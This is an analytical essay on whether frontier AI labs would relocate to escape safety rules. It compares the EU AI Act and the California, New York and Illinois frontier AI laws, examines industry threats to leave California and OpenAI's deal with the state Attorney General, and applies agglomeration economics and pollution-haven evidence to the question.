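# How firmly frontier AI labs are tied to where they are, and whether safety rules would drive them away

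## Frontier labs, safety rules and the different ways of leaving

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each needs research staff and compute, which is processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Labs use compute to train models on very large amounts of data and then to run them for customers.

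Several governments have written safety rules for these companies. Each of the five labs has more than one location, which people overlook when they make the common objection that strict rules would drive the labs to another US state, an allied country or China. The table gives the labs' positions at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Legal home | Headquarters | Main research offices | Main data centres |
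|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas (in use since 2025); Microsoft's cloud sites |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | San Francisco, London | Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (in use since 2025); other cloud sites |
| Google DeepMind | England (DeepMind's UK company); Delaware (its parent, Alphabet) | London | London; Mountain View, California | Google's own sites, among them Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio |
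| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park, New York, Paris | New Albany, Ohio (opening planned for 2026); Richland Parish, Louisiana (under construction) |
| xAI | Nevada | Palo Alto, California | Palo Alto | Memphis, Tennessee (in use since 2024) |

(SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought xAI in February 2026.)

Four of the five have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) claims 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies for California, without naming the list it counted from. None of the four has its legal home in California, and the large data centres in the table are all in other states. California has the offices and the people in them, so a threat to "leave California" must refer to moving those, or to something that happened before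 anyone proposed a rule.

### What arbitrage means

Opponents of safety rules mostly have in mind an affirmative safety requirement, under which a developer must show that a system is acceptably safe before training or releasing it. The company bears the burden of proof, much as a drug maker does when seeking approval for a new medicine. Weaker rules don't impose that burden. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish what it does about risk, and an audit rule requires it to let an outsider check.

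Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity is done so that a rule no longer applies, while the activity continues. A lab that moves to Texas but is still covered by the rule has not engaged in arbitrage, nor has a lab that stops training large models, because it has given up the activity. Arbitrage risk is the chance that a rule loses its effect because the regulated activity moves out of its reach.

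The worry that a safety rule will lose its effect is different from the worry about losing jobs or tax revenue. A thousand engineers could move to a neighbouring state while the rule still bound their employer. The rule could also lose its effect without any engineers leaving, if it applied only to training runs inside the state and the company rented its chips across the border.

### Six things that "leaving" can mean

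1. Reincorporation changes the state or country whose company law governs the firm. It is a matter of filings and votes, and nobody has to change desks.
2. A new headquarters address changes which office the company calls its main one. Executives may follow, or may not.
3. Moving staff means that the researchers and engineers themselves go to work somewhere else.
4. Moving compute means training or running models in data centres elsewhere, either by shipping chips or, more simply, by renting or building capacity in the new place and letting the old capacity go.
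5. Expansion elsewhere puts new hires, offices or data centres in another place while the existing ones stay.
6. Withdrawing a product means that the company no longer offers a model to customers in a territory, wherever its people and machines are.

Only the third and fourth are relocation in the sense of moving the staff and equipment that do the work. The first two can lead to headlines about a company "leaving" when hardly any of the work has moved. Expansion is harder to classify because it takes nothing away from the original site at first, but ten years of it could leave that site a small part of the company.

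### What brings a company under a rule

A location-triggered rule, such as a ban on training models above a certain size within a state, applies because the work is done in the territory. A market-triggered rule, such as a safety standard for imported cars, applies because the product is offered in the territory, wherever it was made. A company can't escape a market-triggered rule by relocating. Only the last of the six moves escapes it, and a company that makes that move loses its customers in the territory.

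Some statutes use both triggers and join them with "or". The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final vote, uses nearly the same words for its duty to file a disclosure statement with the state. The next table compares the six moves under the two pure types and this mixed one.

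| Move | Escapes a location-triggered rule? | Escapes a market-triggered rule? | Escapes a rule with both triggers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporation | No | No | No |
| New headquarters address | No | No | No |
| Moving staff | Yes, if the rule attaches to their work and all of that work goes | No | No, while the product stays on offer |
| Moving compute | Yes, if the rule attaches to training or running models on local machines | No | No, while the product stays on offer |
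| Expansion elsewhere | Only for the work done at the new site | No | No |
| Withdrawing the product | No | Yes | No, while development or operation continues in the territory |

To escape a rule of the mixed type, a lab has to move its development work out of the territory, run nothing there and give up its customers there. The words "in part" make this even harder, since on a plain reading a small New York research office that contributes to a model is enough to keep the lab covered. Neither text defines "operate", so a model could arguably operate where the chips are, where the user is, or both.

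Paper moves do badly in every column because none of the rules described below depends on where a company is legally based. Putting the model into a small separate company would not avoid the heavier duties in New York and Illinois either. Those duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Selling the model to another owner would also be noticed, because a change of ownership obliges the developer to renew its disclosure statement.

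Market-triggered rules miss models that a lab never offers to anyone outside the company. A lab can train a powerful model and use it only internally, for example to speed up its own research. The location of the work matters a good deal in this case, so a rule that also applies based on where the work is done has an advantage over a sales-only rule, even if no company would leave.

### The main rules

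The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. All providers must produce technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

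California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, wherever they were trained. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics objected to new liability for harms, a requirement to build in a way to shut a model down, and identity checks on cloud computing customers. Violations that did harm or put the public in imminent danger could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

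Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the law. Under the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

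SB 53 is less explicit than New York's law about what triggers its duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the California law has no clause limiting it to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The law defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, not where, and requires the model report when a model is deployed, meaning that a third party can use it. Singer and Phillips-Robins read the law as requiring the report when a company releases a new frontier model in California. On either reading, a lab that moved its offices to Texas and went on selling to Californians would still owe the report. MultiState suggests that New York's wording could help protect its law against challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a US state may burden trade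 between states. California's broader law may therefore be more exposed to such challenges.

According to the attorneys Pozza, Scott and White, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the earlier text with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and adds a required disclosure statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and operating without a current disclosure statement can bring a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

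Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the governor's signature to 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July. The disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and yearly independent third-party audit follow on 1 January 2028. The penalties match New York's. Latham & Watkins read the law as covering developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois.

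None of the five labs has its headquarters in Illinois, but the state's law can still apply to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will deploy their advanced models in those states anyway. That seems right as long as compliance costs little compared with sales there. It would be less clearly right for a single small state with a very expensive rule.

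### Proof, audit or disclosure

None of the enacted US laws imposes an affirmative safety requirement. California and New York require companies to make disclosures and to abide by what they have disclosed. As Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a framework must include, but it does hold a company to the ones it chooses. A lab would not break any rule by writing a lax framework and following it. An earlier draft of SB 53 required third-party audits for some systems, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

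Illinois restored the audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audit is still fairly narrow. Under the engrossed text, the auditor assesses internal controls, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports, and describes any material deviations. Nobody has to conclude that the model is safe, and a bad audit does not in itself stop a release.

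The EU rules require more than that, because providers of the most powerful models must reduce the risks they find. Providers still do not need a licence under the Act before releasing a model, and the Commission can demand that they restrict or withdraw it only after release. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to requiring proof, as its signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they judge a model's risks acceptable.

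SB 1047 came closest among the American texts. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required them to assess the model before release. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a regulator's approval.

The penalties differ at least as much as the duties. The heavier state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and far less for the largest labs. The EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue or more. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest covered model. The labs' behavior once the EU and state laws were in force is therefore good evidence of how they respond to disclosure duties with small fines. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond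 to an affirmative safety requirement that could hold up a release, because a delay of some months might cost a lab far more than any of these fines.

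## What companies and their critics have said about leaving

No US state has enacted an affirmative safety requirement for frontier labs, so people who argue about one often rely on what companies have said they would do. The best-known statements date from 2023 to 2025. Most are predictions that other firms, or engineers in general, would leave, and few are promises by a company about its own plans.

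### Altman in Europe

In May 2023, EU legislators were adding duties for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a narrower text. He told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI kept selling there.

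Altman was talking about withdrawing a product, which would at least have escaped the Act, though at the price of OpenAI's European customers.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Predictions that companies would leave became much more common in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. In June, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). The trade group Chamber of Progress explicitly predicted, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that technology companies would "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. It particularly blamed a provision requiring developers to sign a safety certificate under penalty of perjury.

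On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. She supported AI governance in general but warned that this bill would create "unnecessary risks for both the public and California's economy". According to Lovely, she also thought the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was still at a very early stage.

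The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, then publicised a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors. According to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, the study concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state because of uncertainty about who would be liable for what.

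The figures in CalChamber's account measure how large the industry is. In 2023 one AI-related sector had an average of 3,496 establishments in California and 111,259 employees, who earned $24 billion in total, or about $216,000 each. If all of them filed their taxes as single people, they paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The account adds that California received $17.6 billion in capital gains taxes that year, up from $7.6 billion a decade earlier, and concedes that AI companies produced only a portion of it. (CalChamber calls this a 32% increase. It is about 132%.)

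None of that is an estimate of the bill's effect. The loss would depend almost entirely on what share of the industry left, and CalChamber's account gives neither a figure for that share nor a method for finding one. If 1% of the sector's income tax went, the state would lose about $19 million a year, and if half went, it would lose $930 million.

The sector also includes many businesses the bill would not have covered, since very few of the 3,496 establishments could have been developing a model expensive enough. A defender of the study could answer that start-ups build on the large models, so a rule for a few developers affects them too. LeCun made a similar argument when he said that Meta would be fine but start-ups would die without openly released models. But he was predicting that start-ups would fail, not that they would relocate. Moving to Nevada would not give a start-up access to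 a model that Meta had decided not to release.

CalChamber also cites Forbes for the figure that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California, which the Governor's office used a year later. The industry's size is a reason to worry about losing it, but equally a sign that firms have strong reasons to be there.

Opponents continued to criticize the bill after an Assembly committee amended it in mid-August. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes were more about optics than substance. OpenAI came out against the bill the following week. In a letter described by Fortune (2024), it argued that regulation should be left to the federal government and claimed that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Linklaters, a law firm, quotes OpenAI as arguing that the bill would "push talent out of California". That is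 a different prediction, because engineers can change employers and cities while companies stay. OpenAI did not commit to leaving in either version.

Wiener replied that the claim made no sense, because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Lovely thought an exodus unlikely for the same reason. A lab that moved to Austin but kept its Californian customers would have paid for both the move and compliance. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, which opposes "heavy-handed" regulation, nevertheless accepts part of this argument, noting that the size of the state's market often makes compliance with its laws a national default.

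The reply doesn't address every concern. A company could have kept its best models out of California, and a founder could have decided that the liability wasn't worth taking on in any state. California would have lost something in either case, even though no company would have relocated.

Newsom vetoed the bill after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an intense lobbying campaign. According to Linklaters, he objected mainly to the bill's design, which singled out the largest models and ignored smaller, specialised ones that might be more dangerous. The veto left untested both Encina's forecast and the opposite one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill and predicted that it would not stifle AI progress in the way its critics expected.

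### Softer bills in 2025

The next year's bills were milder, but the warnings continued. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, a front-page story in the Los Angeles Times of 9 November, summed up the industry's message to politicians as a threat to leave if they didn't back down. Activists told her that the tactic seemed to have worked, because some politicians had weakened or dropped their proposals. The continuation of her story, Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025), describes a gentler approach, in which companies let policymakers know that other states also wanted their investment and jobs. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) quotes a blunter description from the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that wanted stricter rules: "They threaten to hurt the economy of California."

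Legislators did soften their AI rules considerably that year. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 became weaker after industry lobbying, with late amendments that removed third-party audits, cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and relaxed reporting duties. According to CalMatters (2025), a bill that would have banned harmful chatbot conversations with children outright failed, while one that only required protocols for suicidal users became law.

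It is much harder to say how much of this the talk of leaving caused. PYMNTS, for example, attributes Newsom's veto of AB 1064, the failed chatbot bill, to concern that the restrictions could prompt technology companies to flee. But the passage it quotes from his veto message says that children need to learn to use AI and can't do so if the state keeps them away from it. He may have had both reasons and gave the more appealing one publicly. Besides making threats, the companies lobbied heavily, and Meta put $20 million into a political committee focused on California, as Insurance Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) reported. The activists who credited the threat had also just lost, which gave them a reason to describe the other side's methods as blackmail.

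Insurance Journal reports that the same argument was made against another bill, AB 412, which would have made companies disclose the copyrighted works they used to train their models. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, said he couldn't see why the legislature would harm "the golden goose", and his group estimated that the bill would cost the state at least $381 million in revenue. The group's backers include OpenAI, Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

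### OpenAI and the Attorney General

OpenAI is the only frontier lab whose possible departure became part of a negotiation with California. The dispute was about charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm, which in 2025 it wanted to turn into a company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have sued to stop the change. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions urged him to act.

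OpenAI had $19 billion of funding that depended on its restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. In May 2025 the company conceded that the nonprofit would keep control. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. In *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan*, Malik relays the Journal's description of leaving as a last-ditch option.

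An OpenAI spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle that the company was proud to be Californian and had "no plans to leave". Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported the denial and noted that OpenAI was among the fastest-growing office tenants in the state and had signed leases for about 800,000 square feet.

A move probably would not have helped. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so California already treated it as an out-of-state charity, and the state's law covers such charities if they do business or hold assets there. Moving the headquarters to Texas would also not have affected Delaware's own review, which the Delaware Attorney General (2025) says took more than a year.

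Altman spoke to Bonta in October. According to Asianet Newsable's account of another Wall Street Journal report, Altman said that he wanted OpenAI to be based in California and that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to file a lawsuit. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to the state's economy, and San Francisco's mayor had called Bonta to stress that the company was still in the city.

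On 27 October the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in which Bonta agreed not to object. News coverage, such as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, mentioned a pledge to stay in California. That pledge is worded more loosely than the headlines suggest.

Under paragraph 1, OpenAI will keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and headquarter the new for-profit company there too. Both commitments are subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law, which are directors' legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the organisation. If the directors concluded in good faith that the mission required a move, they could argue that paragraph 1 allowed it.

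Under paragraph 19(d), the nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to relocating either headquarters outside California. The memorandum gives him no express power to refuse. He may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the move, and under paragraph 20 a notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed, so he could probably extend the 21 days by asking for more information. To block the move, he would then have to persuade a court. He would have some grounds, because he gave his consent in reliance on OpenAI's statements, reserved all his rights, and can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

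The promise also covers only the headquarters, a term the memorandum never defines. The preamble says that OpenAI will keep hiring and expanding its offices in the state, but no numbered paragraph sets a minimum number of employees or requires any research to stay. OpenAI could build its next large research office in Texas without notifying Bonta.

OpenAI gave California a qualified promise not to leave, which it had said it had no plans to do anyway. The promise conceded very little, and Bonta would have had little reason to want it if nobody had thought the company might go. According to Asianet Newsable, he also got commitments on advance notice of major changes and on the independence of the nonprofit's board. Critics thought the terms were too weak. In May 2026 more than 50 organisations asked him to reopen the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026),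 though their complaint was about the charitable mission and its money.

### Why threats are cheap, and why they can still work

A company can talk about leaving without committing to anything, and it can deny the plan the next day. Legislators can't see what a move would cost the company, so they can't tell from the talk alone whether it is already planning to move or has every reason to stay. Both kinds of company therefore gain equally from the talk. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A trade association risks even less by making them, because it predicts that unnamed members will leave, and no member has to explain later why it stayed.

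A threat to leave is credible only if moving would free the company from the rule and cost less than obeying it. Moving out of California would not have freed a company from SB 1047, so the cost of moving hardly mattered. Leaving Europe, as Altman threatened to do, would have freed OpenAI from the rules there but seemed unlikely to cost less than obeying them. A threat is also more credible if the company has already spent money on moving, for instance by signing a lease in another state or relocating senior researchers there. In September 2025, OpenAI's visible spending on offices strongly suggested that it would stay in San Francisco.

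Threats to expand elsewhere are easier to believe than threats to leave, because expanding doesn't require current employees to move. PYMNTS reports that companies warned California they would direct their expansion outside the state. Other states, including Texas, were courting them. A governor who cares about jobs may give in to such a threat even if the rule would still apply to the company.

A legislator may act on a company's threat to leave even if she thinks it unlikely. Suppose she accepts CalChamber's figure of $1.86 billion in yearly income tax and sees a 5% chance of losing all of it. Her expected loss is $93 million a year, which she can defend in a budget hearing. Nobody can give her a comparable figure for the catastrophe that an outside audit might prevent. Dropping the audit can then seem prudent, and the rule loses much of its force even though every lab stays where it is.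 The result for the public may be much the same as if labs had engaged in regulatory arbitrage.

Such concessions need not last. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on two subjects where he had vetoed bills in 2025, companion chatbots for minors and automated decisions about employees. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that the chatbot law requires independent child safety audits. The new laws differ from the vetoed bills, so he may have signed them because he liked them better. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that on 18 September he also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. If he vetoed the 2025 bills because he feared companies would leave, that fear did not prevent him from acting a year later.

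## What economic theory says about when a firm leaves a cluster

Moving to escape a rule makes sense for a company only if moving costs less than complying. Economists call the clustering of firms and workers in one place agglomeration, and the extra value a firm earns by being there its agglomeration rent. A company that leaves the cluster gives up this rent, which is part of the cost of moving.

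### Why firms cluster and stay clustered

Economists usually start with three reasons for clustering, which they take from a chapter on specialised industries in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890). Firms in the same place share a labour market, so an employer can quickly find people with rare skills, and a worker who loses one job can find another without moving house. They also share suppliers, who can specialise because they have many customers nearby. Ideas spread too, because people in the same trade meet, talk and change employers. A frontier lab, for example, might hire an engineer who has already trained large models for a rival a few streets away.

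Marshall's reasons explain why a cluster is useful, but they are less help in explaining why it stays in one place once other places become cheaper. Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, modelled this with two regions. In the model, manufacturers want to produce on a large scale, which favours a single site, and to be near most of their customers, which saves on transport. But where customers live depends partly on where manufacturers are, because factories bring workers, who spend money. Each firm that arrives therefore makes the region more attractive to the next.

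In the earlier working paper of the same title, Krugman (1990) describes a critical boundary up to which manufacturing divides equally between the two regions. If transport then gets slightly cheaper or economies of scale slightly stronger, all manufacturing can end up in one region, the "core", while the other becomes the "periphery". A region can become the core because it had a head start, even if it has no natural advantage.

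### How much a core region can charge

Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, examined how clusters affect tax competition. In the standard theory, governments competing for mobile capital push each other's tax rates down. A firm in a cluster is less mobile than that theory assumes, because it would lose its agglomeration rent by leaving. The government of the cluster's region can therefore set higher taxes than its rivals without driving firms away, up to a limit that depends on the rent.

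Suppose business owners in the core earn 25% more, before tax and adjusted for the cost of living, than any one of them would earn by moving out alone. An owner is indifferent between staying and leaving when (1 − outside tax rate) = 1.25 × (1 − core tax rate). If the outside region charges 10%, the core can charge up to 28% before any owner gains by leaving alone.

Charging the full 28% would still be risky. The outside region might cut its own rate to try to win the whole industry. If it were willing to go as low as 4%, the core's limit would fall to about 23%. Baldwin and Krugman compare the core to a monopolist that keeps its price just low enough to deter competitors from entering.

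If the core taxes the industry so heavily that it leaves, lowering the tax again may not bring it back, because the other region now has the 25% advantage. If that region charges 10%, the old core would have to pay owners a subsidy of 12.5% of their earnings to win them back. If the old core sets any rate between that subsidy and a 28% tax, the industry stays in whichever region it already occupies. This is the best theoretical reason for caution about a very expensive local rule, because a legislature that drives the industry out can't bring it back by repealing the rule.

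Baldwin and Krugman also looked at European taxes between 1965 and 2000. Corporate tax revenue as a share of GDP was always higher in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The gap widened until the mid-1980s and then narrowed, mostly because the poorer countries collected more. This does not look like a race to the bottom. But rich countries might tax more for many other reasons, and Baldwin and Krugman call their measure crude.

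Their model covers taxes on income earned in a territory, which resemble a location-triggered safety rule but not a market-triggered one.

A bigger problem in applying the model to AI is that its rent comes from savings on transport between producers and customers. The rent is therefore largest when trade is fairly easy but not free, and it vanishes when trade costs nothing. A lab can serve a customer in Tokyo from a data centre in Ohio at almost no extra cost, so the model, taken literally, gives it no agglomeration rent. A lab's rent has to come instead from the labour market and spread of ideas that Marshall described. Baldwin and Krugman expect their results to hold in a wide range of models with agglomeration rents, which seems reasonable, but we can't work out the size of an AI lab's rent from their equations. That requires data on what firms and researchers gain from being in the Bay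 Area.

### When leaving pays

For a single firm, the argument comes down to an inequality. The firm leaves when

f × C > A + M/T

where C is the yearly cost of the rule and f is the share of that cost which leaving avoids. A is the yearly agglomeration rent, M is the one-off cost of moving, and T is the number of years over which the firm spreads it.

In an invented example, a lab has a rent of $1 billion a year, a moving cost of $2 billion and a horizon of four years. Its threshold is $1 billion + $2 billion/4, or $1.5 billion a year. A disclosure duty that costs $20 million a year is one seventy-fifth of that.

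A rule that delays the lab's main release by two months every year is much more expensive. If the lab has revenue of $12 billion a year and loses all of it for those two months, the delay costs $2 billion. Leaving then saves money if it avoids more than 75% of that cost.

| Illustrative rule | C per year | f | f × C | Above $1.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty, location-triggered | $20 million | 1 | $20 million | No |
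| Two-month delay, location-triggered | $2 billion | 1 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Two-month delay, half avoidable by moving | $2 billion | 0.5 | $1 billion | No |
| Two-month delay, market-triggered | $2 billion | 0 | $0 | No |

Under a purely market-triggered rule, f is zero, however high the cost. A lab deciding whether to withdraw its product would instead compare the cost of the rule with the profit it makes in the territory. The value of f also depends on the rules in the destination. If a lab moved its staff from California to New York, it would exchange one disclosure law for a nearly identical one, so f would be close to zero even if both laws were location-triggered.

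The $2 billion figure is probably too high for a two-month delay, because customers would keep paying for the lab's older models. If the lab lost only a fifth of its revenue in those months, the delay would cost $400 million, and moving wouldn't be worthwhile even if it avoided the whole cost. But a lab that fell two months behind a rival could also lose customers permanently, which would make C larger than the revenue lost during the delay. Whether an affirmative safety requirement would make moving worthwhile depends mainly on how long approval takes and whether competitors face the same wait.

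T should be how long the firm expects the difference in rules to last. If it expects other states to copy the rule within a year, T is 1 and the threshold in the example doubles to $3 billion. If it expects the difference to last ten years, the threshold falls to $1.2 billion. A subsidy offsets A, so an offer of $300 million a year from another state would lower the original threshold from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion.

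When a firm expands elsewhere, M is close to zero, and the firm gives up the rent only on its new employees. If a location-triggered rule did become expensive, the effect would probably appear first in where labs hired, perhaps years before they moved an existing research team.

### The government's next move

The inequality treats the rule as fixed, but a government can change it after a firm has moved. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the sequence as a game with three steps:

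1. A government decides whether to regulate. It normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where enforcement is cheapest.
2. A company complies, evades the rule or withdraws from the market. Evasion here means moving the activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country.
3. If companies evade, the government tolerates it or extends the rule to conduct elsewhere.

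The game can end with no regulation, with products that comply, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or with withdrawal.

Google Books is their example of evasion that worked. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. Readers in Europe could use the service, but Google avoided liability under EU copyright law because the copying had taken place outside the EU.

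A US appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data in response to a warrant wherever they store it.

In terms of the inequality, step 3 sets f to zero after the company has paid M. The company then loses its agglomeration rent every year and gets nothing in return, unless it pays to move back. A company that expects this has good reason to stay. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare partly for this reason. However, they don't count cases, and their model doesn't estimate what each choice is worth to either side.

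They also point out that evasion costs much less for digital services than for bulky goods. Online gambling companies, for instance, have long served customers in countries that ban online gambling. A frontier lab would struggle to do the same, since many of its customers are large firms that can't openly buy from an illegal supplier.

The EU's AI Act, which applies beyond the EU's borders, largely started at step 3. Lancieri and colleagues still see a gap in it. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU. A developer may therefore have a reason to train its models elsewhere and sell them in Europe, much as Google did with its scanning.

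When several governments each set their own rules, companies can also share the profits of evasion, through jobs and tax revenue, with a place that keeps its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example. Governments may respond by harmonising their rules, or they may insist on their own and accept that companies will build separate products or pull out. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among allies.

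Lancieri and colleagues suggest in a shorter summary of the work that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several federal safety measures, could encourage companies to move operations to the United States. For a California lab looking to avoid safety rules, that makes another US state a more obvious destination than a foreign country.

### Evidence from polluting industries

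Economists have for decades tested a similar worry about environmental law, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that strict rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. A 1995 survey of the research found that environmental costs had not appreciably changed patterns of trade.

Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), suspected that averages were hiding the effect of environmental rules on trade. For each of 382 US manufacturing industries in each year between 1978 and 1992, they compared spending on pollution control, as a share of materials costs, with net imports (imports minus exports), as a share of the industry's shipments. If rules drive production abroad, net imports should rise when an industry's environmental costs do. They controlled for tariffs, the industry's use of skilled labour and capital, and anything that stayed constant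 in an industry or affected all industries in the same year.

They then measured how hard each industry was to move, using the cost of transporting its products, the value of its buildings relative to sales, and its geographic concentration. Cement scores high on the first two because it is expensive to ship and needs a costly plant.

| Industries and trade | Change in net imports when environmental costs rise by 1 percentage point | Elasticity |
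|---|---|---|
| All industries, all countries | +0.20 points (not statistically significant) | 0.04 |
| All industries, trade with countries outside the OECD | +0.25 points | 0.2 |
| Hardest to move (top fifth on all three measures) | +0.2 points | 0.04 |
| Median on all three measures | +0.96 points | 0.2 |
| Easiest to move (bottom fifth on all three measures) | +1.5 points | 0.32 |

(The article's text calls the last three changes decreases, but its positive coefficients mean increases.)

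The elasticity is the percentage change in net imports for each 1% rise in environmental costs. A 20% rise in those costs would therefore raise net imports by less than 1% in the industries that are hardest to move and by about 6% in those that are easiest to move. The effect is real, and eight times as large in the second group, but it does not amount to a mass departure of industry. Ederington and colleagues also found that the most polluting industries tended to be hard to move, which helps explain why earlier studies found so little effect.

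Their results support one half of the threshold better than the other. Industries with expensive plants responded significantly less to environmental costs, as expected if M matters. The estimate for geographic concentration was not statistically significant, and its sign reversed when they included all three measures together. So the best test from another field doesn't confirm that agglomeration, which supposedly keeps AI labs in the Bay Area, holds firms in place.

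I wouldn't count it as strong evidence against the idea either.

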